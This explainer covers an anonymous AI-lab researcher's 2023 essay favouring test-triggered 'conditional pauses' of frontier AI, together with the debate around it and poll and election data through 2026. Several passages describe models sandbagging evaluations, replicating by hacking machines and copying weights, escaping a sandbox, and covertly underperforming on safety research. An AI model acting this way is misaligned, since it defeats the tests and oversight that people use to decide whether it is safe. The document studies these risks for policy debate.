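# "Aim for conditional pauses": an anonymous lab researcher's case in the 2023 AI Pause Debate

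## What was the 2023 AI Pause Debate, and where did this post stand in it?

"Aim for conditional pauses" is an essay on whether, and when, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence should have to stop. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company published it on 25 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. The essay was among the last entries in the Forum's debate that month on pausing AI.

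The debate followed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In it, the institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab paused, but people began to seriously discuss slowing AI down as a strategy. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the debate's closing summary, Scott Alexander calls the letter a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported, and says people signed it to back one of the positions it compromised between.

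On 8 September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a debate series on those positions. West did not expect the participants to agree, but hoped to clarify which policies were on offer, why each might help or harm, and what work remained. The format was loosely based on Cato Unbound, an online magazine of essays and replies. There would be three posts on 16 September, then one a day from a different author, with the participants commenting on each other's work. Eleven people agreed to take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The line-up later changed a little. The EA Forum's index of the posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, includes an entry by a writer who signs as Remmelt and was not on West's list, and none by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who was. There was also less debate than the name suggests. Alexander complained that most people "posted their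 manifesto and went home".

### What "pause" could mean

An unconditional pause applies immediately to every model above a fixed size or power, regardless of test results. The size limit is usually a compute threshold, a cap on the computation a developer may use to train a model. Under a conditional pause, developers can keep improving their models unless one crosses a set threshold on tests of how dangerous it is. They must then stop improving capabilities until they can show that they have the risk under control.

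These tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a bioweapon. The author's example is autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, was already testing models for this. The author imagines a rule that would require a developer to pause once its model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The developer could resume only after showing that the risks from this ability would not arise.

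Two objections to pauses recur throughout the debate. The overhang objection is that chips and methods would keep improving while training is paused, so capabilities would jump when it resumes. The racing objection is that a pause would let less cautious developers catch up with those who comply.

### The post's two theses and five goals

The author opens by claiming, with "moderate-high" confidence, that a conditional pause is a better goal than an unconditional one. The author also claims, with "moderate" confidence, that building significant public pressure for a pause would be bad, because the labs would then put their effort into looking good to the public. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what matters once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The author signs as AnonResearcherMajorAILab, which places them inside the industry that a pause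 would regulate but doesn't identify their company.

To support the first claim, the author compares five goals by how good the result would be if their supporters got their way, and leaves feasibility for later.

The position at one end of the spectrum is "full steam ahead", in which labs scale up as fast as they can, run safety tests only when they don't get in the way, and release their models openly so outside talent can help. The author thinks this would drastically increase existential risk.

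Under iterative deployment, society would treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do) like many other new technologies. Developers would release a system, watch for harms, design fixes, and keep the ability to roll it back. The author prefers this to full steam ahead because people could notice and fix problems before they became existential, and those fixes might keep working as models improved.

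The next option is a conditional pause, by which the author means regulation, not a promise by companies. The rules would be based on fairly standardised evaluations and leave some room for error. Much would depend on the details, but the author rates this well above iterative deployment and can imagine it taking "a significant bite" out of the overall risk. The author gives some weight to the objections about overhang and racing, but these problems seem to them less bad than continuing with a model that could plausibly be very dangerous.

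An unconditional temporary pause would immediately ban models above a compute threshold. The threshold would have to keep falling, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. The author assumes that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world fall by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) each year, so the threshold would have to be a hundred times lower after four years. Eventually, either another form of governance replaces the pause, or the threshold falls so low that somebody breaks the law and builds AGI anyway. The author considers this kind of pause "clearly inferior" to a conditional pause and is unsure whether it is even better than iterative deployment.

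The last option is an unconditional permanent pause. Besides restricting training runs, governments would forbid new model designs and training algorithms, better chips, forecasts of what larger models could do, and even the study of how existing models behave. They would also watch research fields for any new route to AGI. The author tentatively considers this the best outcome on the list, either as it stands or with one tightly controlled government project working towards safe AGI. A world able to coordinate that well could probably handle its other large problems too, so it would need AGI less urgently, and human intelligence could eventually provide many of the same benefits. The author does not extend this approval to a version that begins as a temporary pause and then relies on extreme surveillance once the compute threshold gets very low.

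The author ranks a permanent ban first, then drops it, citing a widespread consensus that it is not a realistic option. This is reasonable as practical advice, but it means the conditional pause wins only among the options considered feasible, and the comparison was supposed to leave feasibility for later. The consensus was also incomplete, as one of the other debate entries shows.

### Where the other entries fall

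Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, opposed a pause, a position near iterative deployment on the post's scale. Belrose argued that a pause would limit safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push development underground or abroad, and make a fast takeoff more likely. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far stronger in days to months.

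Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI was unsure about brief pauses and opposed indefinite ones. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date, and argued that sustaining such a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy did not want a pause yet, but proposed a US regulator that would license the most advanced systems and have emergency powers to halt development. This resembles a conditional pause, except that an official's judgment would trigger it instead of a test score. The anonymous author found the proposals fine but not ambitious enough.

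David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, is harder to place because the proposal combines a fixed size limit with case-by-case review. Manheim thought that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate temporary pause, and argued for an internationally negotiated moratorium. In the meantime, Manheim wanted every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and permitted it. In a second entry, *How could a moratorium fail?*, Manheim wrote that the biggest surprise of the debate was how misleading its terms had been, because many opponents were arguing against something that supporters had not proposed.

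Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, another research group, was the participant whose position was closest to that of the anonymous author, who agreed with Stein-Perlman's entry and thought it made very similar points about which goals are good. Stein-Perlman focused on what makes one slowdown better than another. In an email that Alexander printed, Stein-Perlman explained that a few leading labs on friendly terms would find it easier to coordinate near the end, which is a reason to worry about any pause that lets more labs catch up.

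Holly Elmore, a full-time advocate for a pause, argued for taking the case to the public, and is towards the strict end of the scale. Elmore told Alexander that people who campaign for a pause mostly want a long one, during which researchers might solve alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) or, if they don't, humanity at least stays alive.

The strictest entry was Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed even a short voluntary halt but thought that only a long pause with international enforcement would give humanity a realistic chance. Below that entry, Bensinger described a global pause lasting several decades as a workable path to survival. This is close to the option that the anonymous author had set aside because it was generally agreed to be unrealistic.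 The two disagreed more about the danger than about politics. Bensinger expected smarter-than-human AI to be fatal whichever lab built it first, so the racing objection hardly mattered. The anonymous author strongly disagreed with that premise and so cared which labs a pause would hold back.

Two entries fall outside the scale. Quintin Pope of Oregon State University argued that AI will be easier to control than people are, and that the danger to fear is the concentration of power. He thought a pause could reduce that concentration by binding all the leading labs, which would let others catch up, or increase it by binding only half of them, which would put the rest further ahead. Remmelt wanted to use existing laws to restrict AI companies, starting with support for artists and writers whose work the companies had copied as training data.

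The anonymous author read these entries before publishing and added short replies to them. The author had not expected so much opposition to any moratorium, or so much optimism about alignment, and would have also argued for a conditional pause over no pause had they known. Most of the essay compares a conditional pause with an immediate ban, and its case against Belrose's position is rather thin.

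### Alexander's five categories

In October 2023 Alexander sorted the debate differently. The open letter had asked for a "simple pause", which the organisers could not find anyone to defend, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so a six-month halt might change nothing, and if it did slow them down, it would invite both the overhang and the racing problem. Belrose's position was "no pause". Bensinger's was a "total stop", which Alexander also saw in the background of Elmore's entry. A total stop appeals to people who expect AI systems to deceive their examiners, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), or who think that even testing such systems could be catastrophic.

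Only the remaining two categories matter for this post. A "regulatory pause", which Alexander associated with Manheim and Larsen, lasts until governments have built an agency able to examine new models. A "surgical pause" is timed to make the best use of a limited delay. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous. The best length depends on the lead over less trustworthy rivals. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, Alexander reckons the West should pause for 1.9999 years. In theory, a leading lab could do this alone.

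Alexander classified "Aim for conditional pauses" as "surgical", which is right about timing, since the author also wants the halt to come later, when researchers have stronger models to work with. The tests address a weakness Alexander saw in the surgical approach, that nobody may know when AI is on the verge of becoming dangerous.

A surgical pause ends when the developer's rival catches up, whereas the author's conditional pause ends only when the developer produces enough evidence of safety, even if that takes longer than its lead lasts. The author also wants regulations that bind every developer they cover, rather than a pause by one lab alone. In that respect the proposal is more like Alexander's regulatory pause, in which officials might check whether a model can hack computers or spread copies of itself, which is much the same test as the author's. But a regulatory pause would halt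 frontier development while the agency is being set up, whereas the author would let development continue until a model fails a test.

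## Why pause when tests show danger instead of pausing at once?

The author gives five reasons for preferring a pause triggered by a dangerous test result. One is that safety researchers would have more time with powerful models, since companies would already have built them when the pause began. The author expects this to help a great deal with many kinds of alignment research. They first made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, because most of that work uses small models anyway. They dropped the exception because the design of AI systems may change a lot as the systems become powerful, and interpretability researchers would do better to learn of such changes early.

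Waiting to pause until tests show danger would also give society practice in handling stronger models. As people use these models, developers and officials can observe how misuse happens instead of speculating about it. Some safeguards, such as software that flags unusual use, work better with real usage data.

Two more reasons are political. First, most people accept the principle "if an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it", so the remaining question is where the danger starts. A ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 sets the threshold at a point many would dispute, and the author expects opposition to shrink as the condition becomes less restrictive and more clearly tied to harm. Second, a conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing.

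### Would a later pause last longer?

The author's remaining reason, about which they are "very uncertain", is that a pause that starts later will probably last longer.

The author argues that if a world just worried enough to pause at GPT-4 waited instead, the potential harms of GPT-5 would persuade more people, and the resulting pause would last longer than the early one would have. This comparison holds the level of worry fixed because someone choosing between policies can't choose how worried the world is. A world that bans models above GPT-4 before seeing GPT-5 must be very worried about AI and would keep its ban for a long time, but that worry would explain both the early start and the length of the ban.

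One commenter thought that the rising cost of a pause could outweigh this. A fivefold increase in scale might one day automate another 1% to 7% of a country's economy, so a month's delay would cost far more than in 2023, and competition between developers would be fiercer. The author agreed that this was a large part of their uncertainty, but guessed that clearer risks would matter more, because fear of harm seems to drive policy more than economic cost does, as in the COVID lockdowns. They worried more that governments would come to see powerful AI as essential to national security. If pausing does get more expensive every year, that is a reason to pause immediately.

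Events up to early 2026 support the commenter's view. In announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that governments had acted slowly despite rapid advances in AI, and that public policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company had hoped that models crossing danger thresholds would build agreement on the need to act, but found that this was not happening by itself. However, the author's mechanism may need visible harm, and a test result is much less vivid than an accident.

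### What an immediate pause does better

The author concedes that an immediate ban has four advantages, but regards only the first, that it is easier to explain, as clearly large. The author guesses that campaigners get about five words of the public's attention, so even a little extra complexity hurts. An immediate ban is also easier to implement correctly, but governments routinely enforce rules far more complicated than a conditional pause.

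A size limit is also harder for companies to manipulate. The author thought this might matter in the long run, but didn't expect the leading companies to game the rules soon, because they seemed to care at least a bit about safety. The author cited the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction risk, and OpenAI's Superalignment commitment. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. That commitment is now weaker evidence, because both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

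The author trusted labs less in the comments. When someone worried that labs would pass the tests with brittle fixes, the author replied that OpenAI and Google DeepMind definitely pursue goals such as outperforming competitors, though their leaders have some concern for safety. That gives little reason to expect them not to game a test. Limits on model size also have loopholes. Belrose predicted that companies would build models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently.

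The last advantage of an immediate ban is that it is less likely to come too late. The author proposes making the trigger for a conditional pause so sensitive that the risk of pausing too late becomes tiny.

### The trigger, and the limit that has to fall

The post's main example of a trigger is a model completing 80% of subtasks with 80% reliability. Even a model that was 80% reliable on every step would complete a ten-step sequence only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), assuming one try per step and independent failures. The trigger would therefore come some way before dependable replication. A model that can retry needs less improvement to replicate dependably. With two tries per step, its success rate would rise from 11% to 66%.

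A cruder version would start the pause once a model passes 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC Evals used to test for autonomous replication. The author did not think highly of this proposal and would have preferred a harder test. They mentioned it because it is concrete, more closely tied to danger than "anything above GPT-4", and very unlikely to trigger a pause too late unless takeoff is really fast.

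An immediate ban also needs a threshold, which has to be lowered over time as training gets cheaper. The author puts the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given ability at a factor of about three, based on estimates by Epoch AI. Better algorithms divide the computation needed by 2.5 each year, and better hardware divides the price of computation by 1.32, for a combined factor of 3.3. Over four years, the cost would fall about a hundredfold, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million.

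This calculation combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, but only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. A limit written in operations would therefore have to fall about 39-fold (2.5⁴) over four years to keep out the same abilities. Cheaper hardware accounts for the other factor of three. It lets more people afford to break the law, which makes the limit harder to police but doesn't require a lower one. The author's hundredfold figure overstates how far the limit must drop, although a limit that falls 39-fold every four years still ends up covering a great many computers.

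### Objections from the debate

Belrose put numbers on the overhang objection. If the computing power per dollar of AI chips keeps doubling every 2.5 years (a factor of 1.32 a year), it will be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause and 256 times as high after a twenty-year one. Belrose also raised the racing objection.

The author weakly agreed, but thought the objection applied mainly to an immediate pause. A conditional pause would come later, when companies had less room to increase their spending and progress was slower. It would last only while developers improved their safeguards. Its wider support would also make it easier to enforce on everyone. A commenter pointed out that AI systems doing AI research might speed progress up instead. The author replied that the pause should begin well before anyone builds such systems, unless alignment gets much better first.

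Overhang and racing are therefore at least as serious a problem for an immediate pause as for a conditional one. So is the risk that better algorithms could give another lab the forbidden ability during the pause. The author proposed to keep testing the strongest models during the pause, tighten the rules if necessary, and withdraw any model that outsiders had improved past the threshold. For withdrawal to be possible, developers must not publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall a published model.

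In the comments, Manheim defended the interim ban on very large models, doubting that anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk. Manheim also thought that any general system powerful enough for serious misuse would be powerful enough to escape control. The author answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is itself such a criterion. The author also expected misuse to become possible before escape, because a model that helps a criminal doesn't have to hide what it is doing, and the criminal can carry out the steps the model can't.

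Manheim and the anonymous researcher both wanted work on the rules to start immediately, and Manheim was willing to accept a conditional pause. They differed more over when to check a model. The researcher wanted to test it after training, because a developer who has to prove safety beforehand will either stop or lie. But tests of dangerous abilities need interpretation, which makes them harder for an official to apply than a count of the operations in a training run.

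Another commenter liked the idea of pausing as late as safely possible, but couldn't see why that moment hadn't already come. They gave a 70% chance that AI would need only 0.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute (roughly 3 to 300 times as much) to go from automating a modest share of human cognitive work to automating all of it. At the author's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a developer with a fixed budget would gain that much effective compute in one to five years. An immediate pause leaves the largest safety margin in case AI advances that quickly.

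The author replied that, as long as companies follow the rules, a conditional pause can fail to prevent an existential catastrophe only if a model copies itself out of the developer's computers during training or testing, or succeeds in hiding its abilities by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The author thought that a human in the model's position would probably fail at both, and called the chance of either happening before a model could pass 10 of the 12 tasks "negligible". The commenter ended up fairly content with a well-designed conditional pause.

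A third commenter argued that a 1% risk of the next model escaping during training was already enough to forbid training it. The author answered that researchers could evaluate models at GPT-4's level pretty well, and that those models did not seem capable of autonomous replication. They saw no good reason to expect a GPT-4.5 to differ. The 1% figure alone doesn't justify a ban, because a ban is only worth having if it lowers the total risk, and the author thought this one would raise it. The commenter avoided the overhang and racing objections by assuming a global pause that governments would lift gradually. The commenter's point about training is still a good one, and it applies only to the conditional pause, because testing finished models gives no protection against a model that becomes dangerous during training.

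### Do the tests give a clear warning in time?

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe the 12 ARC Evals tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools such as a command line. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles.

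No agent completed any of the other eight tasks:

- setting up a Bitcoin wallet
- counting the dogs in a picture
- finding the email addresses of a company's new employees
- installing an open language model on a rented server
- writing a language-model agent
- making the agent's own program restart automatically
- obtaining a consenting student's login with a fake email
- retraining a model to handle longer texts

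The best agent passed 4 of the 12 tasks, far short of the trigger of 10. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks easier than real replication, so a model that could replicate should pass nearly all of them, and a trigger set at 10 would tend to be reached before a model could replicate. But they warned against taking comfort from low scores, because they had not trained the models further for such tasks and better supporting software might quickly improve the results. They also did not think their tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training. Such tests would partly answer the third commenter.

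Models have improved a great deal since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) puts their success rate on hour-long software tasks at over 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 5% to 60% in the institute's measurements of self-replication ability between 2023 and 2025.

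They also cite RepliBench, a 2025 set of replication subtasks, where the result depends heavily on how success is counted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. That is 75% of the groups, close to the author's 80%. But a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a single task requires only about a 7% chance per attempt, far below 80% reliability.

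Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence. Each model had to break into another computer, copy a language model onto it and get the copy running, without human help. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures leave out attempts that the models refused. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate to about 15%.

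The targets were deliberately weak, each with one simple vulnerability and no further defences. The researchers gave the models the target's address, but the models had to find the vulnerability themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, an open model, instead of their own. Air and colleagues think finding suitable computers on the real internet is probably the main remaining obstacle.

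Even so, the author's answer to Belrose partly relied on slower progress than this. A small version of Qwen also copied itself in 33% of attempts. No regulator could withdraw it, because anyone can download it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, nevertheless classes the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one weakly in favour and one weakly against. Neither shows a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. In 2023 every agent failed to install a language model on a server, a task that is now just one step in a longer test. A rule based on the 12 tasks would therefore probably have started a pause by now, but one that required realistic replication would not have. Air and colleagues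 note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped using autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

Later evidence also bears on the two failures that the author thought so unlikely. Air and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which an Anthropic model escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, although it did not copy its weights. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. These incidents make it riskier to set the bar much higher, but they don't show that the author was wrong about the order of events, because both models came long after GPT-4 and might well have passed 10 of the 12 tasks already.

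Another difficulty is that test results can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the danger thresholds it had set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological weapons risk from a given model was low, but this wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

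Under the author's rule, a set score would start a pause despite this ambiguity, but the ambiguity would make the pause hard to end. Since the tests can't show that the risk is low, the developer would have to rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and someone would have to judge whether the filters were good enough. Anthropic added safeguards of this kind in May 2025 without waiting for certainty. But it also found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, which matters because the author's proposal needs rules that bind all of them.

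## Why did the author oppose public campaigns for a pause?

The post's second thesis is about how to bring about a pause. Supporters can make their case inside AI companies and to AI researchers, to policymakers, or to the public. The author thought that most people in the debate approved of persuading researchers and policymakers, and that this was already working. Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that included people the author respected, and a California bill, SB 294, had declared an intent to legislate on "responsible scaling".

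The author opposed only public campaigns meant to create pressure for a pause. They did not object to outreach that recruits alignment researchers, and they broadly supported small, vocal interest groups whose members lobby officials. They expected most mass campaigns to fail because real pressure requires reaching a sizeable share of the population, so their argument is about what happens if one succeeds.

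### One advantage and five disadvantages

A successful campaign would create political will. Governments, labs and researchers would feel more pressure to act and would do more. The author called this a huge advantage and asked readers not to judge the question by counting the arguments on each side.

The author expected public campaigns to lose nuance, with the public demanding an unconditional pause because a conditional one takes too long to explain. Citing Goodhart's law, they also expected labs to do safety work that looks good to the public, and policymakers to write rules that look good. They compared such policymaking to environmentalism, giving examples they admitted they hadn't checked, such as bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. They also imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's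 ratings of their answers. Heavy regulation of that method might push labs towards AI systems that improve themselves, which the author thought would be much worse for safety.

A campaign that reaches many people would also make AI risk controversial. The author worried that the history of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology was almost a forecast for AI alignment. A commenter replied that AI safety was well past that point, because neither field had ever had Nobel laureates arguing for it, whereas AI safety had the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The last disadvantage is that a prominent fight over AI could cause deadlock. Politicians sometimes compromise more easily on issues that few voters are watching, so the publicity could stop governments from doing what they would otherwise have done quietly.

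### How public pressure could spoil safety work

The author regarded the effect on labs as enough to decide the matter by itself. One commenter doubted that it was so important, since safety researchers who really care about doing the best work would resist the pressure. The author answered that the researchers' motives were beside the point and gave four examples of what the company around them might do:

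- It gives the safety team staff and computing power only for work that produces splashy announcements.
- It relabels other teams as safety teams because the public likes what they do.
- It rejects the safety team's recommendations for its strongest models if the public would dislike them.
- Its safety researchers censor themselves when talking to colleagues, in case a well-meaning whistleblower leaks an unpopular opinion.

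The author already saw a mild form of outside pressure in labs, which partly decided what to publish by guessing how people worried about AI risk would react. The author thought effective altruists had bad opinions about alignment research and was glad they had little power over lab safety teams. But a team could still answer effective altruists with long, detailed posts. The public would not read those, so the author expected that a team under public pressure would drop the work it believed in and do work the public would accept.

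This argument depends on the belief that the best alignment work happens at the labs. The author's reasons for believing this included access to talent, advanced models, computing power and companies' confidential plans. A commenter weakly held the opposite view, saying that many researchers were reluctant to join the labs and that the most talented ones they knew worked elsewhere. The commenter acknowledged that this might reflect whom they knew. The author replied that if they stopped believing this about the labs, they would have to rethink their position on campaigning. They would probably still oppose it because of its other disadvantages, but with less confidence.

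The argument also assumes that public pressure would make labs' safety work worse than it would otherwise be, but labs already face other pressures. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the computing power it was promised, and a mass movement wasn't the cause. If competition is already depriving safety teams of resources, public concern might bring them more resources as well as worse instructions.

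### Elmore's case for going to the public

Holly Elmore's entry, posted five days earlier, has the highest EA Forum score of any post in the debate. Elmore wanted a global moratorium until it was safe to continue, and thought the public was ready to support one. In an August 2023 poll, 82% of American adults wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately. The anonymous author put less trust in polls, noting that 32% of Americans say animals should have the same rights as people, while far fewer even claim to be vegetarian.

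Elmore thought the strength of "Pause AI" was its simplicity. "Align AI" needs a long explanation and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but a demand to pause would be hard to misread in a harmful way. Campaigners would set the aim, and legislators would work out the details. Elmore also wanted companies to have to show that their products were safe, instead of everyone else having to show that they were dangerous.

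Elmore's model was animal advocacy, where an "outside game" of protest supports an "inside game" of negotiation. The Humane League, an animal charity, wins welfare commitments from food companies and also holds protests, while more radical activists break into farms at night to film the conditions. Companies are more willing to make a deal when refusing would hurt them more. Elmore suggested that with enough public pressure, AI companies might beg ARC Evals to test their models.

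The author agreed that advocacy can work, that a public campaign would have to ask for some kind of pause, and that companies should bear the burden of proof, although the author wasn't convinced that this burden implied a pause. But they expected combining protest with negotiation to work only where the right policy is fairly clear, and in alignment it isn't. They also pointed out that the Humane League is independent of the companies it bargains with, whereas many people working on existential risk work for AI labs. Elmore had argued that "Pause AI" is hard to misread, but the author thought this drastically underestimated either people's ability to misinterpret a message or the harm that could follow.

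The reply is convincing about alignment research, because a public campaign won't demand the right experiments, but it is less convincing about the pause itself. The author had argued that most people accept the principle of not building very dangerous AI, and "stop when AI gets dangerous" fits within the five words the author thought a campaigner would get. Officials would still have to choose the tests, but a ban would also require them to work out details.

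### When is a desperate gamble worth taking?

The commenter who had doubted that public pressure would matter much to safety teams liked the author's points against campaigning but remained unconvinced overall. This was probably mostly because they were pessimistic enough not to mind "more desperate measures". The author tried to reconstruct the commenter's reasoning. A campaign might lower the expected amount of good safety measures but make the outcome more variable, with some chance of a complete ban. If the expected amount is far too low to avert a catastrophe, the extra variation could still improve the odds of avoiding one.

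As an invented example, suppose that averting catastrophe takes 100 units of good measures, and that without a campaign the world produces 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the world has about a 16% chance of reaching 100. A campaign that lowers the average to 75 but doubles the standard deviation to 40 raises that chance to about 27%. But if the world would have produced 120 on average, a campaign with the same effects would lower the average to 115, double the standard deviation to 40, and reduce the chance of success from 84% to 65%.

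As a rule of thumb, the author considered such a gamble crazy for anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe below 50%, and still pretty unreasonable up to 90%, although the details could change that. The bell curve supports the 50% line. If the risk is lower than that, the average outcome is already good enough, so extra variation only hurts. At higher risk, the gamble is worth taking only if the extra variation makes up for the lower average, which is a reason to set the threshold well above 50%.

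The commenter put the risk at 89% on their own reasoning and at 77% after allowing for other people's opinions. The author conceded that 89% was high enough to start considering such gambles, very carefully, but objected that it was uncooperative for pessimists to damage everyone else's work because of their own pessimism. The commenter agreed that acting unilaterally would be wrong but denied betting on an unlikely world, because they thought the optimists were counting on unusually sane institutions. The author thought that hoping for a sane public was the same kind of bet.

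The commenter then argued that people alive today might reasonably accept a pause even if it made the long-run odds worse. In their example, a campaign wins a five-year pause that removes a 55% risk of death during those years, but its side effects raise the total risk from 82% to 89%. The author calculated that delaying a 55% chance of death by five years gains 2.75 years of life per person (0.55 × 5), while adding 7 percentage points of risk later loses 2.1 years (0.07 × 30). On these numbers, people alive today gain about eight months each on average.

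The author noted that this result is fragile. They had estimated that people have an average of 40 years left to live, but used 30 to calculate the loss, perhaps because the later deaths would come about a decade on. With 40 years, the loss rises to 2.8 years and the advantage disappears. The author's main doubt was that the calculation assumes the pause definitely happens and works. A campaign could be big enough to do the damage and still fail to win a meaningful pause, which the author thought might be more likely than success. If the damage occurs either way, the campaign needs about a 76% chance of winning the pause to break even (a loss of 2.1 years divided by a gain of 2.75).

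The commenter's example also assumed that only public pressure could bring about an ambitious pause in time. The author saw no reason to believe this and thought ambitious measures were very doable within about five years without public pressure. More than three years later, that estimate looks optimistic, given Anthropic's complaint about how slowly governments had acted.

### Public opinion and campaigning by 2026

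Americans have not become more supportive of rapid AI development. In February 2026, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from an AP-NORC poll in late September, with 64% saying too fast and 8% too slowly. General unease has barely changed, however. In a separate Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June, compared with 50% a year earlier.

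The author's prediction of controversy has only partly come true. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll that Labow describes, the figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters asked different questions, so the wider gap may not be a trend, and majorities of both parties were still on the same side. Elmore had feared that Donald Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and make it useless to everyone else. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has instead resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage.

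The campaigns have attracted trouble. Elmore led a first protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 and later founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist from another group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. PauseAI did so again in 2026 after an attack linked to someone who had reportedly posted 34 messages in its public chat group. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it.

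It is harder to tell whether radical demands help moderate ones, as Elmore's strategy requires. Elmore believed that radical groups shift public opinion and moderate groups get the credit. A commenter on Elmore's entry disagreed, citing 2018 work by Simpson and colleagues suggesting that violent protest loses support because it makes the protesters look unreasonable, but a radical demand need not involve violence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a later Forum post, cites experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi showed messages about existential risk to some of their 10,800 British and American participants. The messages made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, though the experiments tested warnings rather than demands. The same post credits a three-person team at the campaign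 group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, the kind of targeted advocacy the author favoured.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million in spending by political groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, against $27.9 million by groups on the "tech right". Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that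 Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but voters can say that about an issue without it changing their vote.

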